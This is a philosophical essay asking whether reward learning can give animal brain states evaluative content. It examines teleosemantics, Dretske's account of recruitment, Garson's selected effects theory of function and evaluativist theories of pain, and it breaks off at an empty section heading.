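# Learning from Reward as a Source of Evaluative Content

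## The question and the ideas it depends on

Evaluative content represents something as good or bad for a creature. A swimmer's fear of deep water plausibly has such content, since the swimmer takes the water to be dangerous as well as deep, while a glimpse of blue plausibly does not. Philosophers of mind disagree about which states have evaluative content and where it comes from. One family of theories ties what an inner state means to its job, and several of these theories allow that a state can get its job through learning as well as through evolution. This raises the question of whether learning driven by reward and punishment, within a single lifetime, can give a state evaluative content, or whether it only produces states about colors, foods and distances, together with dispositions to act on them.

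### A light before a shock

A rat is in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. A lamp comes on, and ten seconds later a current runs through the floor on the rat's side. At first the rat ignores the lamp and jumps the barrier only when the shock arrives. After enough pairings, it crosses as soon as the lamp lights and usually avoids the shock. Its brain has changed so that the lamp now triggers an inner state, L, which makes the rat cross.

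What does L represent? The candidates include "light on", "shock coming", "something bad for me is coming" and "get across". Content, in the philosopher's sense, is what a state represents, and a good way to tell contents apart is to ask what would make each accurate or inaccurate. If the experimenter unplugs the shock generator, "light on" is still accurate when the lamp lights, but "shock coming" is now false. If the experimenter plugs it back in and turns the current down to a harmless tickle, "shock coming" is true again, while "something bad for me is coming" is false, or at least badly exaggerated. "Get across" is neither true nor false in any of these cases, because it is something the rat either does or doesn't do.

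Descriptive content, such as "light on" or "shock coming", represents how things are without representing them as good or bad. Evaluative content represents something as good or bad for the creature, to some degree. Directive content specifies what the creature is to do, and the creature obeys or disobeys it. Evaluative content can be wrong, as descriptive content can, and much of the later argument depends on this.

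Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, separates describing from directing by how a state contributes to successful behavior. A descriptive state is useful because its condition already holds or soon will, whereas a directive state's role is to bring its condition about, so producing it would be pointless if the condition already held. One state can play both roles. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the job-based approach, called such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The usual example is the honeybee's dance, which both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. So L might mean "shock coming" and "get across" at once. This combined reading is the main rival to the evaluative one because it explains, without appealing to badness, why a rat reliably gets out of the way.

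We need a theory of what determines content to decide which reading is right. Watching the rat during training won't settle this, because the lamp, the shock, the harm and the need to move all occur together.

### Function, malfunction and error

A theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, where a state has a content that the world fails to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why the simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, doesn't allow for this. When someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper causes the "cat" state. On the simple theory, that state therefore represents paper as well as cats, and the person has made no mistake. Misrepresentation also helps explain behavior. In Shea's example, a rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the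 food because its brain cells misrepresent its location.

In biology, an item's function is what it is there to do, in a sense that makes failure count as malfunction. A heart's function is to pump blood, while the thumping noise it makes is a side effect. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors call it a malfunctioning heart and not some other kind of organ. According to the selected effects theory, an item's function is the effect for which past selection favored items of its type. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed, and thumping did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of this approach take such norms of function to be descriptive. No claim about what ought to happen follows from a heart's function alone. Similarly, a brain state whose function is to produce avoidance does not, by that fact alone,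 make the avoided thing bad.

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on function. In the version Papineau (2016) gives in *Teleosemantics*, if a system whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behavior B, then R represents the condition C under which B will achieve E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain alarm call. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is overhead, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and airplanes set off most of the calls. Selection can favor a signal that is usually false because a monkey that misses an eagle may die, while a false alarm only wastes a glance.

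The frog's fly detector shows a difficulty with Papineau's recipe. Cells in the frog's retina fire when something small and dark moves past, and the frog's tongue shoots out toward it. The frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. Snapping feeds the frog only if the target is food, so the recipe suggests that the firing means something like "food there", which is false when the target is a pellet. But one could equally say that the cells' job is to detect flies, or small dark moving things, and on the last description the frog makes no error when it snaps at a pellet. Where the frog's ancestors lived, these descriptions nearly always picked out the same objects, so past success fits all of them. What triggers the cells doesn't settle which description is right either. Shea points out that the cells could represent flies even if patches of light triggered them, provided that the patches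 attracted flies.

L's content is indeterminate in the same way. L means "shock coming" if the system it drives has the purpose of avoiding shocks, and "injury coming" if the purpose is avoiding injury. The second is much closer to "bad for me", but it may still not be evaluative. Food is good for a frog, but a state can represent food without representing it *as* good, just as a state can represent a left-handed surgeon without representing her as left-handed. A teleosemantic account of evaluative content must show that the condition the state has the function of matching includes the badness itself, not just something bad.

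### Why the question matters for pain

This is an unresolved problem for a prominent theory of pain. Bain sets out the theory in two claims in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*. The first is that being in pain consists in having an experience that represents a certain kind of condition in one's body. The second is that the pain's being *unpleasant* consists in the experience also representing that condition as bad for the person who has it. The theory therefore allows for pains that don't bother the person, such as some pains under morphine, because an experience can represent the bodily condition without representing it as bad. The badness belongs to the bodily condition, such as the state of a foot or hand, and not to the pain.

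Brian Cutter and Michael Tye hold a view of this kind, on which pains represent tissue damage "as bad for us to some degree" (quoted in Gray 2019, *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*). Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, extends the idea to valence in general, the good or bad aspect that pains share with emotions, moods and felt desires. Carruthers argues that valence is a primitive, graded representation of adaptive value that requires no concept of goodness. Kozuch (2018), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, proposes instead that such feelings represent an event's effects on the creature's chances of passing on its genes.

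The view is appealing partly because badness and unpleasantness both come in degrees. One pain can represent an injury as worse than another, just as one experience can represent a wall as brighter than another. The other attraction is that the view could explain how unpleasant pain motivates. Seeing that a boulder is wide doesn't motivate people to act unless they also want to get around it. But when someone's hand is in hot water, the unpleasant pain seems to motivate them to lift it without any further desire, and to make lifting it seem reasonable to them. Bain argues that evaluative content explains this better than the rival theory, imperativism, on which unpleasant pains are commands from the body. Commands don't always motivate, since a child can command an adult to stand up without making the adult at all inclined to do so.

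Evaluativists need to explain how a state comes to have this content. Cutter and Tye identify the badness of a bodily condition with its aptness to harm, meaning its tendency to interfere with the body's biologically proper functioning, and they hold that a state represents whatever it tracks under optimal conditions. As Gray reports, optimal conditions are those for which the system was designed by natural selection "or by some analogous process in the course of ontogenic development". Ontogeny is the development of the individual, so this process could include learning, though the definition doesn't specify which kinds of learning would qualify.

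A cut finger poses a problem for the account. A cut is very bad for someone surrounded by bacteria and only moderately bad for someone in a clean room, yet the same cut would presumably put both people in the same brain state. So the state seems to respond to the cut and not to how bad the cut is. Cutter and Tye reply that natural selection linked cuts of that type to that state because such cuts were very harmful in ancestral environments. Bain regards the dispute as unsettled, and admits that most other evaluativists have said little about what fixes evaluative content. His defense is that nobody has an acceptable reductive theory for any perceptual content. That may well be true, but it only gives evaluativists a reason to be patient, and an account of how reward learning produces evaluative content would help them more.

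### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning from the good and bad results of one's own behavior. The learner is in a situation (left compartment, lamp lit) and takes an action (stay, or cross). It then receives reward, the signal or outcome that strengthens the behavior before it. Punishment counts as negative reward. The learner's policy is its set of dispositions to act in each situation, and learning succeeds when the policy changes to bring in more reward. Many learners also keep value estimates, which are learned quantities that predict the *total* reward to come from a state or an action. The total matters because crossing the barrier takes effort now and the benefit comes ten seconds later.

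Suppose a shock counts as −10, a jump counts as −1, and the rat's early estimate for staying put is −2. If the rat stays and gets shocked, the result is far worse than predicted, so the estimate drops part of the way toward −10, perhaps to −4. The temporal difference formula makes this kind of rule exact. After enough shocks, the estimate for staying is much lower than the estimate for jumping. Carruthers describes evaluative learning in animals in a similar way. An outcome better than expected raises the stored value for outcomes of that sort, and a worse one lowers it. Decisions then combine the stored values with the likelihood of each outcome and the effort of getting it.

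Things that do no harm themselves can also acquire disvalue. Carruthers calls tissue damage and nausea primary punishers, whose disvalue natural selection has fixed. The lamp is a secondary punisher, which gets its disvalue entirely from what it predicts. If someone vomits after eating a chicken salad and then can't bear to eat chicken for weeks, chicken has become a secondary punisher for them in one trial.

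In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner is given the correct answers. A teacher labels each picture "cat" or "dog", and the learner adjusts to shrink the gap between its own answer and the label. The shocked rat gets a bad result for staying, but nothing shows it that crossing was the right move, so it has to find that out by trying things. Reward indicates only better or worse. This is the most natural reason to expect evaluative content from reward learning in particular, and it is a decent one, but it leaves a lot open. A policy can improve without any value estimates if each shock weakens the tendency to stay, and a rat that learned this way might behave just like one that compares predicted values. Reward can also differ from benefit, as when saccharin rewards a rat but gives it no energy. A value estimate that predicts reward perfectly could therefore be a poor guide to what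 is good for the animal, and it is not obvious whether the estimate represents reward or benefit.

### Three tests for evaluative content

A state that learning has produced might have evaluative content, or might only look as if it does. Three tests help to tell.

**The accuracy test** checks whether a state's accuracy depends on how good or bad something is for the creature. We apply it by changing only the value and keeping the descriptive facts the same. For example, the lamp and the current stay the same, but the current can no longer hurt the rat. If L is now mistaken, and a theory of content can explain why, L passes. A state that means only "shock coming" fails, because it is as accurate as before.

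A state passes **the scale test** if it is graded and can be compared across different kinds of goods and harms. A rat that will cross an electrified floor for food when it is starving, but not when it is only slightly hungry, seems to weigh hunger against shock. Carruthers holds that positive and negative valence are separate magnitudes in largely separate brain networks, but that an animal can still compare them directly and trade one off against the other. A detector that responds only to shocks would fail the test. Directive states can pass it, however. Shea notes that desires differ in strength, and an animal can use those strengths to settle which of two conflicting goals to pursue. Imperativists say much the same about commands that differ in urgency.

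A state passes **the motivation test** if it moves the creature to act because of its evaluative content. A state that carries information about harm and triggers flight would fail if the information played no part in triggering the flight. The influence on action can be indirect, so a state would pass on either Bain's or Carruthers's account of how it motivates. Bain thinks an unpleasant pain is itself a motive. Carruthers thinks valence works mainly by influencing decisions, while a separate urge to flee or freeze arises from the same appraisal of the situation.

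The accuracy test matters most because it is the one test that a purely directive state cannot pass, since instructions are neither accurate nor inaccurate. A learned state could be graded, comparable with others and effective at getting the animal to act, but it would be only a strong urge if no change in the animal's real interests could make it false.

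## Dretske: how reward connects an indicator to behavior

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske gave one of the most detailed accounts of how learning gives an inner state its meaning. He wanted to show that what a state means can help explain what an animal does. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen because he wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge. Nerve impulses made his muscles contract, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace all of them without mentioning beer. *It Is What You Think*, an essay on mental causation, describes the worry that a mental event would apparently have had the same effects without its meaning, as long as its neurological properties stayed the same. Dretske compared this to a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass that would have broken whatever her words meant.

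Dretske's solution was that meaning makes its difference to behavior earlier, while the animal is learning. His theory is about belief and desire, and he did not design it to explain evaluative content, but it is still a natural place to look for such content because reward has such a large role in it.

### The bird and the red pellets

Suppose a young bird lives in an aviary where a keeper scatters pellets every morning. The red pellets are grain and the gray ones are clay. The bird can already see colors, so some brain state, C, occurs when a red pellet is in front of it. Call the presence of a red pellet F.

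In Dretske's terms, C *indicates* F. Smoke indicates fire in the same sense, and a wide tree ring indicates a year of vigorous growth. According to *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993), C indicates F only if the probability of F, given C and certain fixed background conditions, is one. Indication therefore can't be mistaken, but it can depend on local conditions. In Dretske's neighborhood, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would not do so in a neighborhood where animals often pressed the buttons.

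At first, C has no particular influence on what the bird does. The bird makes a pecking movement, M, at red pellets, gray pellets and bits of straw. Pecking at a red pellet gets the bird grain, the reward R, and pecking at a gray one gets it clay. Since M brings R only when F holds, and C occurs when F holds, learning strengthens the connection from C to M. After a few weeks the bird pecks when C occurs and ignores the clay.

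Through this process, called recruitment, C comes to cause M *because* C indicates F. If C had instead occurred whenever a cloud passed over, learning would have connected some other state to pecking. Dretske holds that C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and that a state with that function represents F.

The function makes error possible. If a red lamp makes a gray pellet look red, C occurs and the bird gets clay. C doesn't indicate a red pellet here, because there isn't one. But indicating red pellets is still its function, just as pumping is still the function of a diseased heart, so C misrepresents the pellet as red. Dretske counts learned states like this as beliefs, or at least as simple forerunners of beliefs. He borrows the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong's image of beliefs as maps that an animal steers by. These conditions are loose enough that even a trained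 image classifier might meet them.

In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) asked whether real nervous systems learn in this way. Their main case is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons each respond to touch on a particular region of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. When experimenters paired one sensory neuron's activity with a shock to the tail, that neuron afterward produced a stronger gill response. A neuron they had not paired with the shock showed no such change. Later studies located the change at the synapse between the sensory and motor neurons.

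The sensory neurons are good candidates for Dretske's C, and the shock strengthens the connection of whichever neuron's firing predicted it. The connection already existed before training, so the match isn't perfect. Lockery and Stich think this is harmless, since the account only has to explain why learning strengthened this connection rather than others. A bigger difference is that the shock arrived whatever the slug did, whereas the bird gets grain only if it pecks. Lockery and Stich argue that both kinds of learning recruit the indicator of whichever condition predicts the reinforcement. That seems right, but it also means recruitment can happen in an animal that learns nothing about the results of its own actions.

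### Triggering and structuring causes

When the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the furnace starts. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets off the process. The thermostat controls the furnace and not the washing machine because an electrician wired it to the furnace. A full description of the strip and the current would not explain that connection. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, the earlier event that set things up so that a fall in temperature starts the furnace.

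Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm afternoons. Visitors could know everything about the circuit and still wonder why anyone had set it up that way, whether to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke. Dretske's later article *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses a computer to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

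Dretske applies this to animals by treating behavior as a process. The bird's behavior is C's *causing* M, and M alone is only a movement. If someone pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves, but the rat hasn't done anything. So someone who asks why the bird pecked might want to know what set off the movement just now, and the answer would describe the pellet, the retina and the nerves. Or they might want to know why C makes the bird peck instead of preen or fly away, and then the answer has to mention that C indicated red pellets when pecking at them brought grain.

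This is how Dretske thinks content can explain behavior without competing with neuroscience. Neuroscience explains how the pellet triggers the peck, and content explains why the bird's brain is set up so that it does. In a thermostat, the strip's relation to temperature matters only because the electrician knew about it and wanted a warm house. In the aviary, nobody has to know anything about C, because reward connects C to the pecking. Lockery and Stich criticize Dretske but agree that explanations of this kind are needed. They point out that circuitry alone won't explain why one rat presses a lever when a light comes on while its identical twin doesn't, so the explanation has to include the rats' histories.

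### What the recruited state represents

C indicates red pellets, but in this aviary it also indicates grain, food, and that pecking now will bring food. Arguably it also indicates that something good for the bird is within reach. If C represented this last condition *as such*, recruitment by itself would produce evaluative content.

Dretske's rule is that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to cause M. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) doubts that the rule is precise enough. He describes a box in which the experimenter closes one switch to turn on a light and another to connect a bar to a food dispenser. A trained rat presses the bar when the light comes on. Its inner state indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that pressing will bring Rat Chow and that pressing will bring food. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich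 is willing to rule out the power grid, but he finds no principled way to choose among the other conditions.

His other example comes closer to evaluative content. A dog, Fido, has an owner who beats him when drunk and who fumbles with the lock when he comes home drunk. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. His inner state indicates the sound, the owner's drunkenness and nasty mood, and that Fido will be beaten unless he hides. Even this last content is descriptive, since a state can represent a coming beating without representing it as bad.

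Lockery and Stich illustrate the problem with a case from Dretske's own book. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from milkweed, and birds that eat them soon learn to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but lack the substance, and a few monarchs lack it too. Suppose a bird has eaten some of each and now avoids them all. Only the noxious monarchs punished it, so Dretske's rule, as Lockery and Stich apply it, implies that the bird's state represents only noxious monarchs.

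They think this conflicts with ordinary conditioning. Experimenters often train a rat to press a lever when a light comes on but reward only some of the presses, and the rat keeps pressing on the unrewarded flashes too. By the same reasoning, its inner state should represent only the flashes on which pressing is rewarded. But the rat can't tell those flashes from the rest, and it is much more natural to say that it has learned about the light. If instead a state represents everything that sets it off, then the bird's state represents viceroys too and is never wrong.

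Dretske can avoid this problem if he keeps to his strict definition of indication. Where harmless monarchs and viceroys also live, the bird's state doesn't indicate noxious monarchs, since it often occurs without them. It therefore can't acquire the function of indicating them, because a state acquires that function only by having indicated them. For the same reason, the rat's state can represent the light but not "pressing will be rewarded". But content then depends on exactly what else lives nearby. Stich imagines a species of bird that lives across a large region, with viceroys common at one end and absent at the other. The birds' inner state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys and "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common, and there is no principled point in between at which it changes.

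The strict definition also makes evaluative content harder to get. Visible features such as redness are rarely perfect guides to what is good for an animal. A state that starts out as a detector of redness could acquire the function of indicating benefit only in an environment where every red thing was beneficial. This is true in the aviary, but the non-evaluative contents "red pellet" and "grain" fit the bird's history there just as well, and Dretske's account gives no reason to prefer the evaluative one.

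### What the bird wants

In the fifth chapter of the book, Dretske describes a desire for R as a state on which R's power to reinforce depends. When a bird is hungry, for example, getting grain strengthens whatever movement led to it, and when the bird is full, this effect weakens or disappears. The hunger is a desire for food, and not for water or company, because food becomes reinforcing when the bird is hungry. Ludwig describes the view in nearly the same way, taking a pure desire for R to be the tendency for an indicator to become connected to a movement when the movement produces R.

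Desires of this kind are pure because they don't depend on beliefs about what leads to what, as many human desires do. Someone who buys a bus ticket to the beach wants the ticket because they believe it will get them there, and the ticket may never have reinforced any behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) draws a similar contrast between intrinsic desires, for things wanted at least partly for their own sake, and instrumental ones. In a rational person, an instrumental desire is stronger when the underlying desire is stronger and when the means seems more useful.

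The bird's belief and its desire therefore have separate roles. C is belief-like because it represents a red pellet and can be true or false. The bird's desire, which comes from its hunger, helps explain why reward gave C control of pecking, but it isn't part of what C represents. Learning didn't produce the desire in this example. The bird was hungry before it ever saw a pellet, and being rewarded while hungry gave it a new belief.

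The hunger itself might represent grain as good. Some philosophers think that desires in general do something like this. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good. Appearances can mislead, so on their view a desire could misrepresent its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

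Dretske's account avoids the difficulty because it requires only that desires have objects. Saccharin reinforces a hungry rat's behavior, so by Dretske's criterion the rat wants saccharin, or at least sweetness. When the rat gets some, it has what it wanted, and saccharin's lack of energy doesn't make any part of the desire false. The desire fails the accuracy test because it is directed at sweetness but doesn't represent sweetness as good.

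Dretske's idea does better on the scale test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory that ties desire to learning can measure a desire's strength by how much learning its apparent satisfaction would cause. The link between desire and motivation is less clear. Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. On this theory, an animal could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. This sounds odd, and critics including Michael Bratman have objected to theories that allow it. If Schroeder is right, desire does move animals to act, but doing so is not part of what desire is.

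Dretske's account could produce evaluative content if the indicated condition were itself evaluative. Suppose the bird had a brain state, V, that indicated how much good a food would do it, and learning gave V control over feeding because V indicated this. V would then have the function of indicating benefit. But learning strengthens a connection when reward arrives, whether or not the reward does the animal any good, so V's relation to reward, rather than to benefit, seems to explain why V gained control over feeding. A defender could reply that grain is rewarding only because it kept the bird's ancestors alive. This may well be true, but then the value comes from evolution, and learning merely passes it on.

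### Whether content explains anything

Several critics accept that learning connects C to M but deny that C's *content* has anything to do with it. Ludwig argues that C gets its function by being recruited, so it already causes pecking by the time it represents red pellets, and the function comes too late to explain the connection. The connection exists because C used to indicate red pellets, and indicating isn't yet representing. Lynne Rudder Baker raised the related objection that the account is circular, because C's meaning is supposed to explain why C causes M, but C has that meaning only because it causes M.

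One reply is that content works as a pointer. When we cite a belief, we direct attention to the past indication that was causally responsible. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we wouldn't just mention the past indication. Another reply would be that content explains why the connection *lasts*, since the bird keeps pecking for years after training. But the habit persists because C still correlates with red pellets and red pellets still correlate with grain, so the function doesn't seem to explain this either.

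In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argue that the real structuring cause is the past co-occurrence of C and F, rather than even past indication. If C had no reliable connection with red pellets but had coincided with them by luck on forty mornings, the bird's brain would have changed in exactly the same way. Reliability does explain why the two coincide so often in ordinary cases, so Dretske can keep it as a more distant part of the explanation. But Hofmann and Schulte seem to be right that learning responds to what happens on each occasion, not to whether a law underlies it.

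Jaegwon Kim, in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (1991), stresses that Dretske takes reasons to explain actions by *causing* them. This makes the objections more serious for Dretske than for someone who thinks reasons explain in some other way. Kim is best known for arguing that a sufficient physical cause makes a mental cause redundant, and one can make the same argument about the learning period. The synapse grew stronger because certain cells were active together, and we can describe those cells without mentioning pellets. Dretske's best answer is that the cells were active together because pecking at red pellets in the aviary produced grain, so the bird's environment is part of the explanation. This answer defends the learning history's role as a cause, but it doesn't show that representation is also a cause.

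Ludwig also thinks that the account is wrong about what people want to know when they ask for someone's reasons. If we discovered that a man had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still say that he opened a window because he wanted fresh air, even though he has no learning history. Intuitions about such people are not very strong evidence, and Dretske could say that the man has no beliefs yet. A more ordinary problem is that one belief can produce almost any behavior. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on my temper and my other beliefs. Training that connected a state to pecking explains why the bird pecks, but not why it later uses the same information to hide pellets from a rival. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a flexible role in guiding behavior, but Ludwig objects that the reinforcement of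 a particular movement would then no longer be a model of how recruitment works.

Other criticisms are broader. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although some of the ways it fails point toward a better theory. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, considers Dretske's theory the most promising materialist one but argues that causal structures can't give rise to thoughts that are about things.

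Learning may still give C a content, but these objections cast doubt on the further claim that C moves the bird because of that content. The motivation test requires an evaluative state to influence behavior because of its content. A state might come to represent something as bad through learning, yet influence behavior only because of the correlations it had during training. Anyone who uses Dretske's account to defend learned evaluative content has to deal with this problem.

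### Why learning, and not evolution or design

Daniel Dennett, in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), questions why Dretske gives learning a special place. Natural selection or an engineer can also make a state's effects fit its meaning. If a moth's ears make it dive when a bat approaches, the fit between "bat" and diving seems just as good as the fit between "red pellet" and pecking.

Dretske treats moths like this differently from the bird because the moth's genes connected its hearing to its wings before it had ever met a bat, and would have done so even if its own inner state had never indicated one. Selection explains why the moths that survive are ones with this wiring. It doesn't explain why this particular moth has it, since a moth gets its wiring from its parents' genes. The bird's brain changed because of what the bird's own states indicated. An engineer's device is like the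 moth in this respect, because the engineer's knowledge explains its wiring.

This is a good reason if the aim is to show that an individual's own states explain its behavior through their content. It is a much weaker reason to deny that innate states have any content, and Dretske later held that evolution fixes the content of experience while learning fixes the content of beliefs.

Ruth Millikan traces the functions of learned states further back, to evolution. In *Explanation in Biopsychology* (1993), she gives the example of ducklings, which have an evolved mechanism whose function is to imprint on them the look of their own mother, whoever she is. If a duckling's mother is Sabatha, the resulting memory has the function of helping it recognize Sabatha, which perhaps nothing has had before. Millikan compares the mechanism to a copying machine. A copying machine's function is to match whatever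 page it is given, so when it is given a new page, its function is to produce a pattern that no machine has produced before. On this view, learning can give a state a new function, but that function still derives from evolution.

Millikan also lists the acquisition of harmful desires, along with the acquisition of false beliefs, among the ways in which cognitive systems fail to perform their functions. Dretske's account of desire doesn't include this kind of failure. For Dretske, a rat that comes to prefer saccharin to food has simply acquired a desire for what reinforces it. Millikan can say that something has gone wrong, if the systems that form desires have the function of leading the rat to what it needs. But a failure in producing a desire isn't the same as an error in what the desire represents. The rat's desire could be harmful without representing saccharin as good.

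## Learning as selection: functions acquired without reproduction

Dretske did not specify what happens in the brain during recruitment. Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, suggests that recruitment could be a kind of selection. Connections between nerve cells compete during an animal's life, and if a connection wins because of something it does, it acquires the function of doing that. If this is right, reward can create functions that the animal's ancestors never had, and perhaps new contents too.

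### From reproducing to lasting

Zebra stripes seem to keep biting flies away. A biologist who calls this the function of stripes usually means to explain why zebras have them. That explanation is puzzling because a trait's effects come after the trait. The selected effects theory solves the puzzle by appealing to past effects: stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, which therefore left more offspring.

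Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, explains why the theory requires selection. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. One counterexample is a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out anyone who comes to fix the hose, so the leak persists because of this effect, but knocking people out isn't its function. A theory that requires selection excludes the leak because the leak never competed with anything.

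Many versions of the theory also hold that an item can have a function of its own only if it belongs to a line of items that reproduce, as organisms and genes do. This excludes synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, because they have no offspring. A synapse can only last or disappear, or grow stronger or weaker. Garson's generalized selected effects theory defines a trait's function as an activity that caused it either to reproduce more or to last longer than its rivals in a population.

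He argues for this by parity. Philosophers accept the selected effects theory because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why traits exist, and allows for malfunction. An item that outlasted its rivals because of what it did meets all three requirements. Requiring copying as well adds nothing, so anyone who accepts the original theory should drop that requirement. This argument won't persuade people who reject the original theory. *Selection is Inescapable*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports an objection to that theory from Dong and Piccinini, that a new mutation can clearly be functional before selection has favored it.

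Experiments on kittens show how synapses compete. When experimenters covered one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and this continued after the cover came off. Kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that responded to both, so disuse alone doesn't explain the change. The open eye's synapses must have displaced the covered eye's. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, since they survived by doing so.

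Reward learning seems to work by retention too, although nobody rewarded the kittens. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, considers a pigeon that gets food whenever it happens to peck a button and so pecks it more and more often. Kingsbury allows that later pecks might count as copies of earlier ones. A copy must exist because of its original and get some of their shared properties from it. Garson thinks it is more accurate to say that the pigeon's disposition to peck outlasts its other dispositions. If so, reward learning involves no reproduction, and it can create functions directly only under the generalized theory.

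### Red food and blue food

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply the theory to a simplified rat. The rat enters a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons fires at red things and another at blue things. Both connect to a third neuron, which makes the rat feed whenever it fires. We can call these connections the red synapse and the blue synapse.

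At first the rat tries to eat everything. When it bites a red thing, the red synapse is active and the rat gets food. When it bites a blue thing, the blue synapse is active and the rat gets nothing. Suppose the rat's brain therefore keeps the red synapse and eliminates the blue one. The red synapse outlasted the blue one because it caused feeding that brought food, so its function is now to cause feeding in certain circumstances, much as the pineal gland's function is to produce melatonin when the light dims.

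A function of this kind gives rise to a content, which the red synapse's activity carries, according to Garson and Papineau. By Papineau's recipe, the activity represents something edible, because feeding succeeds when the rat takes in something nutritious. This is consumer-based teleosemantics, in which a state's content depends on what the systems that use, or consume, the state need to do their jobs. Karen Neander's version instead bases content on how the state arises. She agrees that selection kept the synapse because it fed the rat, but she holds that it represents red things because it responds to them.

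Suppose someone paints a pebble red and the rat bites it. The rat's brain state misrepresents the pebble if its content is "edible", but if its content is "red", the state is accurate and the rat was just unlucky. Neander prefers "red", partly because such contents are more useful to neuroscientists. Garson and Papineau reply that her approach has trouble explaining why the state represents the red object rather than the pattern it casts on the retina, since the synapse responds to both.

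Rosa Cao doubts that a single synapse represents anything so distant. A receiving cell has access to little more than the amount of neurotransmitter arriving at its surface, so she thinks a signal between two cells could at most be about that amount. Garson and Papineau reply that, on the consumer-based theory, content depends on what the behavior needs, however little information reaches the cell. They also accept that large groups of synapses can compete as units.

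This answer depends on how far along the chain of effects we look for the function. Fagerberg and Garson discuss this question for the heart, whose function a cardiologist might describe as pumping and a lung specialist as bringing nutrients to cells. The red synapse excites a neuron, which causes feeding, which gets food into the rat, which nourishes it. The synapse can excite the neuron whether or not there is any food. "Edible" is part of the content only because feeding has the purpose of nourishing the rat. Evolution gave feeding that purpose long before this rat learned which color would set it off.

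### Whether "edible" is evaluative

"Edible" sounds more like a value than "red" does because it depends on the eater. If the rat lost an enzyme it needs to digest red pellets, the pellets would look and smell the same but no longer nourish it. "Edible" would then be false of them while "red" remained true, so "edible" seems to pass the accuracy test.

But food can be digestible and still be bad for the rat. Suppose the rat has eaten so much that one more pellet will make it ill. The pellet is still edible and would still supply energy, but "good for me to eat" is false of it, so "edible" fails the test. It names a kind of thing that is usually good for rats.

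A consumer theorist could reply that feeding succeeds only when it benefits the rat, so the content is "good to eat". The red things in the rat's training were both edible and beneficial, so its history fits both descriptions. Garson and Papineau set such worries about indeterminacy aside. However, the same reply would apply to the frog's fly detector, the monkey's eagle call, and almost any other state that guides useful behavior. If all of these states have evaluative content, such content is too easy to have, and reward learning has no special role in producing it.

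The red synapse doesn't do well on the other tests either. Nothing in the example lets the rat compare red food with a shock or a drink of water, as the scale test requires. The synapse does make the rat eat, but Dretske's problem with motivation returns, because the brain kept the synapse for effects the synapse had before it represented anything.

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, quotes Garson's example of an octopus with a neuron that fires at crabs. The neuron connects equally strongly to a cell that triggers attack and a cell that triggers retreat. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain weakens the attack synapse, so the octopus will probably retreat next time. Garson concludes that the retreat synapse now has the function of causing retreat from crabs. On a consumer-based theory, its activity might then mean "something harmful here", though harm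 raises the same difficulty as edibility.

The example also has a gap, because by its end the retreat synapse hasn't yet made the octopus retreat from anything. It was selected because the competing synapse caused something painful, whereas the theory bases an item's function on what that item itself did. Later retreats that spare the octopus pain could give the synapse the history the theory requires. But punishment by itself only weakens the behavior that led to it, so the generalized theory fits learning from reward better than learning from punishment.

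### Rocks, populations and shared resources

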